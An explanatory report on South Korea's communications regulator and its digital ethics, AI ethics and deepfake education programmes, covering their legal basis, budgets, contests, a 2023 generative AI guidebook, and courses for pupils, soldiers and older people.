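# Digital citizenship and AI ethics education by the Korea Communications Commission

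## The commission and its digital ethics classes since 2009

Digital ethics education is a programme of free public classes in South Korea on how to behave and deal with abuse, false information and exploitation online. The country's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator has run it since 2009 and works on it with the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body. The classes are for people of all ages, from kindergarten children to older people. The programme was called internet ethics education for most of its history, and it now also includes lessons on artificial intelligence (AI).

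Much of the teaching concerns cyber violence. In their yearly national survey, the commission and NIA use this term for online abuse, from verbal attacks and bullying over messaging apps to digital sex crimes. A newer concern is the deepfake, an image, video or voice made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something. The word combines "deep learning", the AI technique behind such fakes, with "fake". Ham recounts in *딥페이크 기술과 투자 사기 광고*, a Korean article on fraudulent investment advertising, that the early cases were pornographic fakes of celebrities and that fake investment advertisements came later.

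### The regulator and its successor

The Korea Communications Commission (KCC) was created in February 2008 and started its digital ethics classes a year later. Its founding law, the *Act on the Establishment and Operation of Korea Communications Commission* (English text from the Korea Legislation Research Institute), placed it under the President and charged it with regulating broadcasting and communications and protecting their users. The President chose two of its five members, including the chair, and the National Assembly recommended the other three. The KCC mostly licensed broadcasters, investigated telecom companies and mediated disputes between companies and their customers.

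The Korea Media and Communications Commission (KMCC) replaced the KCC on 1 October 2025, a date that acting chair Ban Sangkwon also gave parliament two weeks later, according to Asia Economy's *[2025 Audit] BMCC* (2025). The National Assembly had passed the law abolishing the old body and creating the new one on 27 September, with 176 votes in favour and one abstention, according to Asia Economy's *176 Out of 177 Lawmakers Present Vote in Favor, Bill Passes*. The new commission has seven members, three of them standing, and took over media functions from the Ministry of Science and ICT, according to MLex's *Restructured communications regulator becomes Korea Media Communications Commission* (2025). English-language reports also call it the Broadcasting Media and Communications Committee or the Broadcast Media Telecommunications Commission.

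The political fight over the change was about who would lead the regulator. The law ended the term of the KCC's chair, Lee Jin-sook, who petitioned the Constitutional Court against it; the court took up the petition for formal review in October 2025, as Financial News reported in *Lee Jin-sook's Constitutional Petition Against 'KMCC Establishment Act' to Be Formally Reviewed* (2025). The staffing provision mattered more for the classes. It transferred the KCC's civil servants to the new body and left out only its political appointees, according to Asia Economy's *Bill to Establish Broadcasting, Media, and Communications Committee Passes Science Committee* (2025). The programme's staff could therefore continue, and in 2026 the KMCC and NIA were again running its yearly contest together.

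### Why a regulator teaches

The founding Act lists user protection as one of the tasks, but that phrase could cover almost anything. The *Act on Promotion of Information and Communications Network Utilization and Information Protection* (2024), published by the Ministry of Government Legislation, provides a more specific basis, since some of its articles support education in using the internet. Under Articles 41 and 44, education is a protection against harm online, though the two articles differ in force.

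Article 41 provides that the KCC "shall prepare a policy" to protect young people from harmful material online, such as obscenity and violence. That policy includes education and publicity, along with content-screening software and protective technology. Under Article 44, the KCC "may" prepare a policy on education and other activities to prevent harm that users do to each other, including invasion of privacy and defamation.

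The commission's legal duty is therefore narrow. Article 41 requires it to draw up a policy on young people and harmful content, but does not specify a number of lessons, a syllabus or a share of pupils to reach. Classes that teach adults not to insult or defame one another rest on a discretionary power. Parliament has since added a provision on deepfakes to the same Act. By December 2024, the Act's general provisions included Article 4-2, on "policy measures to prevent harm caused by synthesized videos" (KLRI, 2024).

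There is also a practical case for prevention. Under Article 44-7, the KCC could order an online service to block unlawful material only after a separate body, the Korea Communications Standards Commission, had considered it. If the material was defamatory or threatening, the KCC could not issue the order against the victim's stated wishes. Such an order also comes after somebody has posted the message and others have probably read it. Teaching is one of the few ways a regulator can try to influence users before they post, though it may not succeed.

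### What the programme consists of

The contest paperwork lists the KCC as host and NIA as organiser, and NIA also invites schools to take part in the classes. The name of the NIA unit in charge of the 2023 contest translates roughly as "adverse effects response team". Korean officials often speak of the "adverse effects" or "dysfunctions" of digital technology, and policy in this area includes the classes. The classes are meant to limit the damage that comes with heavy internet use rather than to teach computer skills.

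The fullest public account of the programme's scale dates from 2021. Cha, in *KCC "Complete Internet Ethics Education for 1 Million People Within the Year"*, a report for the newspaper Asia Economy, put the project's total operating budget at 5.5 billion won, a little under 5 million US dollars at the time. That money paid for more than lessons. The same plan included:

- a year-round publicity campaign called "Beautiful Internet World", with broadcast programmes, webtoon artists and online creators;
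- a music festival, a content contest and a themed week;
- a guidebook on digital ethics for people who make online videos, with trial classes to go with it;
- a first trial of AI ethics lessons for primary and middle school pupils.

Cha gives no breakdown, so the cost of a class or of a pupil cannot be worked out from the total.

The KCC planned to serve about 1,800 institutions in 2021 with visiting instructors, puppet shows, musicals and teaching aids. Because the pandemic had moved much of school life online, it also expanded its remote teaching, with live classes and performances. The different formats suit different ages, since a puppet show can introduce a five-year-old to the idea that words on a screen hurt, while secondary school students and parents need an instructor who can discuss actual cases.

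At that time the KCC still called the subject internet ethics. By mid-2023 both the classes and the contest were called digital ethics, although NIA's website for the programme still had an address based on the Korean abbreviation of "Beautiful Internet World". The KCC's justification hardly changed. In 2021 its chairman, Han Sang-hyuk, said that internet ethics would become "a basic competency" for life after the pandemic. Two years later the acting chairman, Kim Hyo-jae, used the same phrase about digital ethics.

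For 2026, NIA invited applications from kindergartens and from primary, middle and high schools, according to DigitalToday (2026). The classes are free and differ by level, and the invitation also covered parents and teachers. Schools had until 13 February to apply on the programme's website. Rolling recruitment for university students, older people, soldiers and office workers was to follow after March.

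A school takes part because someone there saw the notice, thought the subject deserved a lesson and filled in the form. The pupils who attend are therefore not a cross-section of the country's pupils, and schools that have little interest in the problem or too much else to do may never apply. The same is true of employers.

### Classes for office workers

Adults were a late priority in practice, although the KCC says the programme has been for all ages since 2009. In 2023 it opened a course for office workers with NIA. It cited its own survey, which found that only 10.4% of adults had received any education in preventing cyber violence, compared with 88.7% of adolescents, as Asia Economy reported in *10% of Adults Have Experience with Cyberbullying Prevention Education*.

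The course dealt with hate speech, digital sex crimes and false or manipulated information, which the KCC presented as problems that any adult can easily run into. It added AI ethics because generative AI, which produces text and images on request, was spreading quickly at work and at home. The organisers offered sessions during lunch breaks to fit the working day. More than 30 companies had applied by the time of the announcement, including Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine, and smaller firms such as CrowdWorks and Theragen Bio.

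Thirty companies is a modest start for a course meant to close a gap of nearly 80 percentage points, and the announcement did not include the number of employees who would attend. The early applicants included technology firms, whose staff probably know more about online harms than most adults. Lunch-break sessions must also be short, so they can cover what counts as an offence and where to report one, but they leave little time for practice or discussion.

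### How many people the classes reach

In 2021 the KCC spoke of teaching one million people by the end of the year. In 2026 NIA set out to recruit about 1,800 schools and 100,000 people. These figures look hard to reconcile because, taken at face value, they would mean the programme shrank by nine-tenths in five years.

The figure of 1 million people was almost certainly a running total. Cha describes it as a national task for 2017 to 2022 that the KCC hoped to finish early, which only makes sense if people taught from 2017 onwards counted towards it. The headline of Cha's report does suggest a single year, as does Han's statement that the KCC would work to provide the education "to 1 million people this year".

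The arithmetic supports this reading. A million people in one year across 1,800 institutions would mean more than 550 at each, unless most took the classes online. The 2026 figures work out to about 56 people per school, or roughly two classrooms. A tally for the years before 2021 would settle the question, but the report does not include one.

If the KCC did reach a million people between 2017 and the end of 2021, it taught about 200,000 a year on average, double the 2026 figure of 100,000. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one included remote teaching, which the KCC was expanding during the pandemic. The 2026 figure comes from a call addressed to schools, when most adult groups were still to be recruited, and it is unclear from DigitalToday's report whether the 100,000 includes them. The number of institutions was about 1,800 in both years, which suggests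 that in-person teaching has stayed roughly level.

Both figures also show how many people the organisers planned to teach, which may differ from the number who attended. In both, a child who watched one puppet show counts the same as a teacher who took a full course.

| | 2021 plan | 2026 recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | about 1,800 | about 1,800 schools |
| People | 1 million, probably counted from 2017 | 100,000 |
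| Groups | whole population | kindergarten to high school, parents and teachers; other adults recruited later |
| Remote teaching | live classes and performances | not specified |

### The content contest

Alongside the classes, the commission and NIA hold a yearly contest in which members of the public make material about digital ethics. The 2026 contest was the 17th, so the first was in 2010 if the contest has run every year. DigitalToday (2026) reported that the theme was "Safe artificial intelligence (AI), shared digital ethics" and that entries closed on 2 October. The KMCC's chair, Kim Jong-cheol, linked the contest to growing public interest in digital ethics as generative AI spreads.

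Entrants choose between two categories. The first is for awareness-raising work: posters, webtoons, videos, short illustrated news cards and, for primary school children only, picture diaries. The second is for lesson plans that schools can use in ordinary subjects or in periods set aside for creative activities. There are 25 prizes. The top entry receives a presidential award and 2 million won, and the runner-up a prime minister's award and 1.5 million won. The organisers scheduled the ceremony for December at the Digital Ethics Expo.

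NIA's *2023년 디지털윤리 창작콘텐츠 공모전 공모안내* (2023), the call for entries to that year's contest, sets out the rules for the lesson plans. Only serving and trainee teachers could enter this category. Each plan had to fill two class periods, in no more than five pages per period, and entrants who reached the third round of judging had to send a video of themselves demonstrating the lesson. Judges gave up to 30 points for usefulness in the classroom, 30 for effectiveness, 25 for relevance to digital ethics and 15 for planning. In the third round, public votes made up 30% of the result and expert scores the other 70%.

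The contest gives the programme a cheap supply of teaching material. Prize money in 2023 totalled 20.5 million won, less than half of one percent of the 2021 project budget. In return, the organisers could use any entry for non-commercial education and publicity, and winners signed a separate ten-year exclusive licence. The contest also brings in working teachers, whose plans are more likely to fit a real timetable than those from a government office.

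Judges awarded the 30 points for effectiveness according to how likely a plan seemed to meet its teaching aims and raise pupils' understanding of digital ethics. They relied on the written plan and, in the later round, the video. The rules did not require entrants to try the lesson on pupils and measure what changed.

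## Lessons on AI ethics and deepfakes

The classes began covering AI in 2021, after a public dispute over abusive talk around chatbots. Cha reported that when the KCC announced its education plan that March, it cited the recent controversy about users' hateful and discriminatory language. Cha names no product, but the timing suggests the controversy involved Iruda, a chatbot from the South Korean company Scatter Lab that had made hateful remarks about sexual minorities. 김, 백 and colleagues later used the case for teaching in *생성형 AI 윤리 가이드북*, a 2023 guidebook on the ethics of generative AI.

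They compare Iruda with Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. In their account, Tay picked up racist and sexist language from users who fed it such remarks, while Iruda's replies came from biased training. A class on user conduct can address the Tay problem directly, but it can do little about biased training except warn pupils that a chatbot's answer may be prejudiced.

Cha reported that the KCC planned an ethics course built around a "virtual experience", with a pilot for primary and middle school pupils. The KCC wanted to make users more aware of their rights and encourage them to use AI and big-data services actively. The announcement gave no number of pupils and included no description of the exercises.

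The KCC planned to extend its teaching to service providers from 2022. This was potentially the more useful half of the plan, because companies, unlike pupils, can change a chatbot's training data or filters. There is no good evidence that this teaching took place. The KCC's work plan for 2022 covered platform regulation, app stores, the rapid blocking of sexual crime material and a counselling centre for people harmed by online services. Cha, in *The Era of OTT and Online Platforms*, mentions no ethics course for AI providers among these measures, although a news report could easily leave out a small project.

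The closest thing to teaching companies how to build safer chatbots was the 2023 course for office workers. Asia Economy reported that it drew some applicants from technology firms, but the course dealt with employees' own conduct online.

### The guidebook on generative AI

The KCC and NIA published the guidebook in December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. Its imprint lists as joint publishers a KCC division and NIA's adverse effects response team, which also handled that year's content contest. The KCC therefore helped to plan and publish the book, but the imprint gives no budget, so how the two bodies split the cost is unknown. The book's authors were two lawyers, the head of an AI ethics association, a professor at a teacher-training university and an NIA researcher. According to a closing note, the contents may differ from the official position of either body.

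The book consists mainly of 24 questions from imaginary users. Each has a short answer and a longer explanation, usually followed by a news story. Many questions are about university exams, confidential company documents or work tasks, so the book suits older students and adults better than young children.

On **false information**, a user who made and spread fake news with AI for fun asks whether this is a crime. The short answer is that anyone who knew the information was false may face prosecution, even if they meant no harm. In the explanation, however, 김 and colleagues write that inventing and distributing such a story is not unlawful in itself, and that liability arises when it damages a real person or company. A pupil who read only the short answer would learn a stricter rule than the one the lawyers describe.

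Another user has sent money after a phone call that used a clone of their mother's voice. The book's practical advice is to call the police, the financial regulator and the bank at once, ask the bank to freeze the receiving account, then get a police certificate and apply for a refund. The book is less helpful on recognising fakes. It acknowledges that ordinary people can hardly tell a good AI image from a real one and that reliable methods are lacking. It recommends searching for confirmation, consulting more than one AI tool and keeping a critical attitude. Asking a second chatbot is a weak check, since two systems trained on similar material can make the same mistake.

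The **copyright** chapter is the longest, with seven questions. Under Korean law only a human can be an author, so a picture or song that AI produces automatically has no copyright. A person who adds creative work can hold the copyright to that part. Other people still can't use AI output freely, because it may closely resemble a copyrighted work. An AI cover song needs permission from the songwriters, other rights holders, and the singer whose voice it imitates. No law in 2023 required users to label AI output, but the chapter recommends it.

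On **personal data and personality rights**, the main advice is to keep identity numbers, card details, passwords and company secrets out of chatbots. The lessons cite a leak in March 2023, when a software fault at ChatGPT showed some users' names, email addresses and partial card numbers to other users. South Korea's privacy regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won. The advice on a chatbot that defames someone is less convincing. The lessons explain that the law cannot punish an AI system, so the user should correct the prompt or supply better information to stop it repeating the claim. But correcting one conversation does not normally change what the chatbot tells everybody else, and fixing that is the developer's job.

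In these lessons, misuse mostly means relying on AI too much. The lessons warn that people who hand every task to a chatbot may get worse at writing, thinking and solving problems. They cite a university guideline and a magazine article for this, but don't present either as a measurement of lost skills. They treat affection for a chatbot as natural but remind readers that chatbots can give false information and cannot keep secrets. In medicine, psychology and finance, they describe AI as a good assistant but a poor substitute for an expert, though they also cite a study in which medical experts mostly preferred ChatGPT's advice to doctors'.

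Whoever submits the work is **responsible** for it. Students may use AI for ideas, outlines and translation, but should finish the assignment themselves and tell the teacher how they used the tool. In the accompanying story, a lecturer at Yonsei University gave an essay zero because one of its two paragraphs matched ChatGPT's output. Employees must check the facts in reports that AI helped to write, and may face criminal charges or a damages claim if they leak company secrets to a chatbot.

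### May a pupil post an AI picture of a celebrity?

One of the copyright questions is close to something a pupil might do. A user has made AI images or videos with the faces of famous people and asks whether they can post them on a personal blog or social media account to enjoy with friends. The answer is no, unless the people shown have agreed.

1. No single statute governs the right to one's own likeness. The right comes from Article 10 of the Constitution. In a 2021 judgment the Supreme Court described it as a right not to have one's face, or other features that identify one, photographed, drawn, published or used for profit without good reason.
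2. Everybody has this right. A classmate has the same protection as a singer, and either can claim damages and demand removal of the picture.
3. The court expressly included drawing. It therefore does not matter that no camera was involved and that the AI system invented the scene.
4. The user cannot easily plead coincidence. To get a recognisable face, they must type the person's name or upload a photograph, and in both cases they have chosen whom to depict.
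5. A small audience is no excuse. If the picture is also obscene or defamatory, posting it even on a personal page can be a crime under the same network Act that gives the commission its basis for education.

A pupil who wants to share the picture must therefore ask the person shown first, and in practice a pop star will not reply, so the safe course is to leave recognisable people out. The answer is a sound rule of thumb, but it doesn't cover harder cases such as satire of a politician, where freedom of expression is a reason to allow the picture.

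It also leaves the most serious case, sexual deepfakes of classmates, out of its 24 questions. None covers what to do on receiving one or how a victim can get it taken down. It mentions obscene fakes in passing, and its introduction warns that a deepfake made as a joke can ruin a reputation. The checklist at the back has ten yes-or-no questions on matters such as naming AI as a source, avoiding hateful content and cross-checking facts, but none mentions deepfakes by name. In 2023 the KCC and NIA evidently saw generative AI mainly as a problem of copyright, accuracy and leaked data.

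### The 2025 course for Seoul pupils

In March 2025, NIA, the Seoul viewers' media centre and the cable company LG HelloVision agreed to run a course called, roughly, "Proper AI and Digital Life". Viewers' media centres are public media education centres under the commission. The partners cited deepfake crimes aimed at teenagers, violent content and unverified information as reasons for the course, according to LG's *서울시 청소년 위한 ‘바른 AI 디지털 생활’ 교육… AI윤리 배운다!* (2025). They also noted that schools were giving each pupil a digital device, which exposes younger children to the same risks.

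The course was for about 350 primary and middle school pupils at 13 schools, or roughly one class per school. The partners sent instructors, supplied the teaching equipment and planned to continue the lessons until August. They listed three main topics: how to use AI properly, how AI can bias information and how to guard against it, and how to make videos on a tablet.

Deepfakes are not among the three topics, although instructors may have covered them under proper use. Making videos could be a good way to introduce them, since a child who has edited a clip knows how easily one can mislead, but LG does not describe the lessons in that detail. LG also has an interest in good publicity, and its announcement includes no plan to test what the pupils learned.

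A contest for primary, middle and high school pupils across the country accompanied the course. Entrants could submit videos, cartoons, posters or illustrated news cards, and the organisers planned 14 awards, including one from the KCC's chair and one from the science minister. The chair's prize is the KCC's only direct role in the announcement, apart from its link to the media centre. LG does not disclose who paid for the lessons.

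### More deepfake teaching from 2026

When the commission released the 2025 Cyber Violence Survey with NIA in March 2026, it promised to strengthen teaching on deepfakes and generative AI ethics for young people. It also promised more classes based on experience and discussion, and more digital ethics education for adults, in cooperation with companies and public institutions. Digital Today reported that 89.4% of teenagers and 87.6% of adults in the survey said cyber violence that misuses AI is serious. Teenagers mainly worried that anyone could be harmed because such material is so easy to make. Adults worried more that the harm could be repeated and long-lasting.

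These answers are a reason to teach through discussion. If nine in ten teenagers already regard AI abuse as serious, another lecture on how bad it is will tell most of them little. They may be less sure what to do when a friend forwards a fake image to a group chat, and a class can talk that through. In Digital Today's account, the commission did not set a number of classes or a budget for the plan.

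The commission's next public step was a social media campaign. *AI가 만든 정보, 일단 의심하세요* (박, 2026) reports that in October and November 2026 the commission invited Instagram and YouTube users to judge whether examples of AI-made false information and deepfakes were real. The campaign combined a "real or fake" quiz with a challenge to check information. Checking is probably a more durable skill than spotting fakes by eye. The guidebook already expressed doubt in 2023 that ordinary people could spot a good fake that way, and a quiz can make players too confident if its examples are easier than the fakes they will meet.

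### The missing curriculum

Critics argue that separate courses and campaigns cannot make up for AI's lack of a proper place in the school curriculum. At a National Assembly hearing on 17 September 2026, Jeong Hyeon-seon, a professor at Gyeongin National University of Education, argued that schools should teach pupils to judge AI output as well as produce it. Jeong had surveyed pupils from primary to high school and found them more eager to learn how to evaluate AI's answers than how to use new media. According to 홍 (2026), in *청소년에겐 AI도 미디어...비판적 사용법 가르쳐야*, schools lack an overall framework for teaching this, and the barriers between subjects make it hard to fit into lessons.

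Bae Sang-ryul of the National Youth Policy Institute reported that more than 25% of pupils believe generative AI's answers without checking them, and that a similar share rely on it whenever they make an important decision. Bae wanted media education to have a secure legal basis and stable funding instead of depending on one-off projects. Eight bills on the subject were before the Assembly, and Bae asked for the law to define media education more clearly and name the ministry in charge.

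This criticism applies to much of what the commission does. Its classes go to schools that apply, and the Seoul course ran in 13 schools for part of a year. A visiting instructor, however good, cannot ensure that pupils study the subject again in the next grade. The commission does not control the curriculum, though, so the solution has to come mostly from the education authorities.

In July 2026, before the hearing, the Korea Foundation for the Advancement of Science and Creativity (KOFAC), a science education body separate from the commission and NIA, had begun a study of AI ethics content for primary and secondary schools. It is examining how pupils and teachers use AI and what happens in classrooms. By the end of the year it is due to produce a guideline that teachers can use within the existing curriculum, with an emphasis on matters such as the exposure of personal data, according to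 송 (2026), in *딥페이크 가해자 10명 중 6명이 '10대'…정부, AI윤리교육 만든다*. The study's title refers to a content framework and ways of linking it with other teaching, which are close to the two things Jeong found missing. A guideline is still weaker than a required part of the curriculum, because busy teachers can ignore it.

The education ministry also intended to issue a guideline on AI use in schools, with checklists for pupils and teachers, in the second semester of 2026. It is preparing an AI education plan that makes ethics a separate strand alongside the principles and uses of AI, as 김 (2026) reports in *AI 손에 쥔 아동·청소년…정부, 이용자 보호체계 강화*. If the ministry carries out these plans, it will address much of the criticism.

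Kim Ju-young, a ministry official, pointed out that most AI services have an age limit of around 14, which in effect keeps primary school pupils from using them. Lessons for that age group therefore have to rely on demonstrations or on tools made for schools. The lessons are still useful because a ten-year-old can receive a deepfake or appear in one without using a chatbot.

The commission's share of this work is mostly technical. At the same policy discussion, its official Kim Hye-suk described a filter that AI companies could add to their services to block harmful answers to children. The commission was also considering age checks that would show a company only whether a user is a minor. Kim reported that the government had included money for the filtering project in its budget proposal, which the Assembly had yet to consider. Such measures would reach the service providers that the 2021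 plan was meant to teach.

Users now formally share responsibility for the ethical use of AI. In August 2026 the government adopted national AI ethics principles under Article 27 of the AI Basic Act, replacing standards from 2020. The seven principles are human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusion, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* reports that users as well as developers are responsible for ethical use, and should neither accept AI's results uncritically nor depend on it too much. According to the preamble, the principles are common values for everyone who develops or uses AI.

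In 2023 the guidebook took much the same view, calling the user's own judgement the most important safeguard. That is reasonable to expect of an adult at work, but harder to expect of the quarter of pupils who trust AI without checking, when their schools have no settled way of teaching them to check. The science ministry plans to provide explanatory guides, checklists and teaching materials for different groups. Teachers would then have AI ethics material from the commission and NIA, KOFAC, the education ministry and the science ministry, which makes Bae's request for one ministry in charge more pressing.

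## Media and telecom courses for soldiers, older people and other groups

Besides its digital ethics classes, which cover how people treat one another online, the commission supports courses in making and judging media and in using phones and other telecom services safely. The Community Media Foundation, a body under the commission, teaches the media courses, and its instructors are also due to visit army units from 2026. KAIT, an industry association, teaches the telecom courses to older people, disabled people and multicultural families, which in South Korea are mostly families with a foreign-born parent.

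### The viewers' media centres

The foundation runs the viewers' media centres, where the public can take classes and get help making programmes. Its legal basis is Article 90-2 of the Broadcasting Act, headed "Community Media Foundation" in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text (2022). The article is in the chapter on viewers' rights and interests, alongside the rules on viewers' committees. In law, the foundation's work therefore falls under viewers' rights, whereas education under the network Act, the basis for the digital ethics classes, is a form of protection against harm.

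The foundation's Korean name means "Viewers' Media Foundation", and English-language reports sometimes use that translation. YTN and the Community Media Foundation's *2025 Global Fact-check Competition* (2025) gives the official English name and the abbreviation KCMF. Korean news reports from 2026 still use the Korean name, so the foundation evidently kept it when the KMCC replaced the KCC.

The centres came out of a public access policy. The policy aimed to open broadcasting to viewers and let communities and minorities speak for themselves, according to *A Study on the Function and Role of Community Media Center*, which examined centres run by the broadcaster MBC. *인천시청자미디어센터의 효율적 Public Access Channel 활성화 방안에 관한 연구* (2018) describes how public access works in Incheon, a port city near Seoul. Residents plan and produce programmes with training and production support from the centre, and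 a public access channel shows them on cable television or another service.

People can now reach an audience on YouTube without a cable channel. Judging what others publish has become more important, and the foundation now promotes fact-checking too. In its 2025 contest with YTN, a news broadcaster, teams had about seven weeks to submit a written fact-check report. About four experts from Korean universities and media judged the reports, and six winning entries shared roughly 10 million won. The contest probably attracts people who already like checking claims.

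Lessons on AI draw on both skills. The foundation's Seoul centre was a partner in the LG HelloVision course for pupils, which included making videos on a tablet. The new classes for soldiers include practice in checking deepfakes.

The foundation has 12 regional centres and ten "media sharing buses", which take its classes to places far from a centre. In its 2025 plan, the KCC promised to set up media education centres and send more buses to rural and mountainous areas and to people with disabilities, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *KCC Announces its 2025 Action Plan* (2025).

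The commission's 2027 budget plan would double funding for media training at the foundation to about 2.4 billion won, according to Money Today (2026). The commission's total request rose by only 13.2%, to 34.6 billion won, according to The Korea Times' *Media watchdog seeks $25.2 mil. budget for AI transformation, fact-checking* (2026). The plan also provides 2.5 billion won to build each viewers' media centre, slightly more than the foundation's media training budget for the year.

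### Visiting classes for soldiers

On 11 June 2026 the KMCC and the defence ministry agreed to expand their teaching for serving soldiers to cover AI and media skills. The agreement revises one that the KCC and the ministry signed in 2019. Digital ethics classes were already reaching about 40,000 soldiers a year, according to 홍's *방미통위-국방부, 군 장병 AI·미디어 교육 시행* (2026).

Forty thousand people is a large group for the digital ethics programme, but a small part of a conscript force of several hundred thousand. They are probably in addition to the 100,000 people NIA aimed to recruit for 2026, because including them in that total would leave only about 33 places per school.

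The main addition is a visiting course on AI and media. The foundation is to teach it in different versions for three groups: officers and non-commissioned officers, enlisted soldiers, and the officers responsible for troop education. Training the last group could have the widest effect if they repeat the lessons in their own units, although 홍 does not report such a plan. The course combines:

- digital citizenship in the age of AI;
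- an understanding of constitutional values;
- making media content;
- practical exercises in checking deepfakes and other false or manipulated information.

Constitutional values are an unusual subject for a media course. They may have been included because troops entered the National Assembly during President Yoon Suk-yeol's brief period of martial law in December 2024. Soldiers also need to recognise false political information, and one class could cover both the constitution and deepfakes.

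The KMCC intends to use the foundation's centres and buses to reach soldiers at remote and front-line posts, which makes sense because they cannot easily visit a city media centre. But the same ten buses also serve villages and disabled people, and the two bodies announced no target for how many soldiers would take the new course.

Under the agreement, the share of the existing digital ethics classes devoted to preventing illegal online gambling is also to rise from 15% to about 30%. Unless the classes become longer, the time for all other subjects combined would fall by nearly a fifth. The commission and the ministry evidently consider gambling the more urgent problem for soldiers, but 홍's report contains no figures on how many of them gamble.

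The two bodies also plan to develop a smartphone app that blocks harmful websites. Lessons rely on a soldier's own judgement, while an app can stop a known gambling site from opening. The app won't block sites missing from its list, so the lessons are still useful, and soldiers can keep using what they learn after they leave the army.

The defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, expects soldiers with AI and communication skills to do well in civilian life and make the country more competitive. The KMCC's chair, Kim Jong-cheol, spoke of soldiers growing into digital citizens. The share of classes about gambling is to double, although that subject has little to do with either aim.

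### Telecom and AI safety for older people and other groups

At the end of March 2026, the KMCC and KAIT appointed 141 instructors to teach people who are especially at risk when using digital services. Classes were to begin nationwide in April. DigitalToday reported that they would cover precautions when using telecom services, preventing harm from those services, using AI services safely, and operating smart devices.

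The national police helped update the material on phone fraud. Voice phishing, in which criminals trick people by phone into handing over money or personal details, had reached its highest level yet. The lessons also cover the harm that can follow a data breach. A criminal with a leaked list of names, phone numbers and telecom companies can ring a customer, give the right name and company, and offer compensation for the leak in return for a bank account number. The customer could not have prevented the leak, but can learn that a caller who knows such details may still be a fraudster.

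AI makes phone scams worse because a caller can imitate a familiar voice. The KCC and NIA's 2023 guidebook mostly advised people on what to do after sending money to a scammer who used a cloned voice. The KAIT classes try to reach people before they send money, when they can still hang up and call the relative or company on a number they already have. This doesn't require them to tell a real voice from a fake one, which may be too hard for anyone on a bad phone line.

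The organisers redrew the teaching materials with diagrams and cartoons to explain difficult telecom terms. This should help older learners and people who read little Korean, though pictures alone won't help blind learners. Posters on preventing and responding to harm will go to senior centres, welfare centres and similar places, where they can reach people who never attend a class and remind those who did of what they learned.

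South Korea has more than ten million people aged 65 or over, about 70,000 for each instructor, before counting the other groups. The commission and KAIT announced the number of instructors but no target for learners, and an instructor might teach every week or only a few times a year. On any reasonable assumption about how often they teach, most older people will not attend a class in 2026.

Older people also need help with more than fraud. Open Net Korea's *Presentation of the Research Report on the Need for Digital Media Literacy* (2025) describes a survey of older people by the internet-rights group and the Inclusive Society Research Institute. It presents them as more vulnerable to both phishing and misinformation, and links the research to the political polarisation that followed the martial law declaration. None of KAIT's four subjects covers how to judge news or political claims.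 An older person who wants to learn that would do better at a viewers' media centre, if there is one nearby.

### Different ideas of success

The courses overlap in subject, especially on AI, but they prepare people to do different things.

| Course | Learners | What a successful learner does |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers' media centres | general public | makes a programme; checks a claim before believing it |
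| Digital ethics for soldiers | about 40,000 soldiers a year | obeys the law online, including the ban on illegal gambling |
| Visiting AI and media classes | soldiers of all ranks | makes media content; tests a suspected deepfake |
| KAIT classes | older people, disabled people, multicultural families | uses a phone and AI services without losing money or personal data |

The three kinds of course would treat a faked video of a bank manager differently. At a media centre, learners might ask who made it and look for the original footage. A digital ethics class would teach them not to make or spread such videos. A KAIT instructor would mainly aim to stop them from withdrawing or transferring money, whether or not they could explain what was wrong with the video.

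Success is easiest to see in the centres' production classes, because each learner leaves with a finished programme. The programme shows skill with a camera and editing software, but a polished video can still be full of mistakes. *A Study on the Effectiveness of Viewer-Media Center* (Kim and Yoon, 2020) instead used media literacy scores to evaluate and compare the centres' courses, in order to identify which ones the centres should concentrate on. Scores are a better measure of whether learners can judge media well, provided the questions test judgement and not just familiarity with equipment.

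Lessons on rule-keeping and fraud prevention leave no such product for an instructor to mark, because the intended result is that a soldier does not gamble or a pensioner hangs up on a fraudster. Organisers have published the number of instructors and the share of a lesson that covers gambling, both of which are easy to count. These figures describe the teaching but do not measure whether learners remember it.

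### The division of work with other public bodies

Two other public bodies run similar classes. 박's *방미심위, 청소년 미디어 윤리교육 확대* (2026) reports that the content standards commission, which reviews broadcasts and online material, teaches media ethics to high school pupils using its review rules and mock review sessions. The Korea Press Foundation, which is under the culture ministry according to Media & Learning's *Korean Press Foundation*, sends instructors to schools to teach pupils how to read and judge news.

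This division by subject is no longer very clear. The standards commission's classes cover sexual deepfakes and hate speech, which are also digital ethics subjects. The press foundation has added video, advertising and AI to its lessons on news, according to *Media Literacy Education in South Korea in the Age of AI* by Park, a manager at the foundation. Park reports that more than 46,000 students attended in 2024. The foundation trains and certifies its own instructors and has produced over 3,000 teaching materials and lesson plans.

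The press foundation also works with KT, one of the country's main telecom companies, on AI ethics and digital citizenship. Their programme supported 349 schools in the first half of 2026, according to *KT, 부산 중학생 대상 AI 역량·윤리 교육…체험형 프로그램 운영* (서, 2026). For example, on one day in August, student volunteers from KT taught AI ethics and led team exercises at an arts middle school in Busan, and pupils practised recognising deepfakes and fake news. In the afternoon they watched a play about young people on social media and discussed how to separate fact from fiction. Apart from the play, the content was much like what an NIA or media centre instructor could teach.

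Overlap can be useful, since pupils may need to hear about deepfakes more than once and a school that one organiser turns down can try another. But schools already have several providers, while a remote army post or a village senior centre has few. It might therefore make sense to divide the work by audience, with the commission concentrating on adults whom school programmes don't reach. The soldiers' course and the KAIT classes already serve some of these adults, but the commission still recruits schools for digital ethics education.

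Money Today reports that the commission's 2027 plan includes money for another provider, a transparency centre under the revised network Act. The centre's legal duties include supporting fact-checking organisations, researching fact-checking and teaching it. The Community Media Foundation already promotes fact-checking, so the commission will have to decide how to divide the work between the two.

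Parliament could settle the wider division of responsibility. At the September 2026 hearing, Bae Sang-ryul argued that the law should name one ministry in charge and that policy should now address gaps in media literacy as well as access. A bus can bring equipment and an instructor to a remote place, but closing a literacy gap takes repeated teaching, and somebody has to be responsible for it. 홍 reports that the office of Kim Moon-soo, the Democratic Party lawmaker who hosted the hearing, plans to draft a new law on media and AI literacy. Naming a lead ministry would be the difficult part, because the commission, the culture ministry and the education ministry each have their own programmes to defend.

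## Evidence on whether the education reduced harm

The available figures do not show whether the commission's education reduced online harm. Most of them cover the whole country, including millions of people who never attended its classes, and many things besides teaching affect these figures.

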